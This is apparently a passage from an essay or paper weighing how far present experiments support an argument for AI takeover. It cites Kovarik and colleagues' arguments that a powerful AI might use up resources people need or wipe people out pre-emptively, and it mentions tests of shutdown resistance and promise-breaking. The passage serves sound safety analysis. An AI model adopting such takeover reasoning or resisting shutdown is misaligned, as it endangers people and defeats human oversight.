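No experiment on a present model can test the last link, because none of these models could overcome humanity if it tried. One argument for that link is that a powerful AI would use up surroundings that people need. Kovarik and colleagues also suggest that people would probably object even to changes they could survive, which might give the AI a reason to wipe them out first. Both arguments are about what would be useful to an AI far more powerful than any that exists. A model's willingness to break a promise about a programming tool does not show whether such an AI would kill people, rule them or ignore them.

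Present tests also miss the most important part of the third and fourth links, which is what would happen once a model had a realistic chance of taking power. They can show whether a model resists shutdown when little is at stake, and whether auditors find a fault when they have time to look for it.
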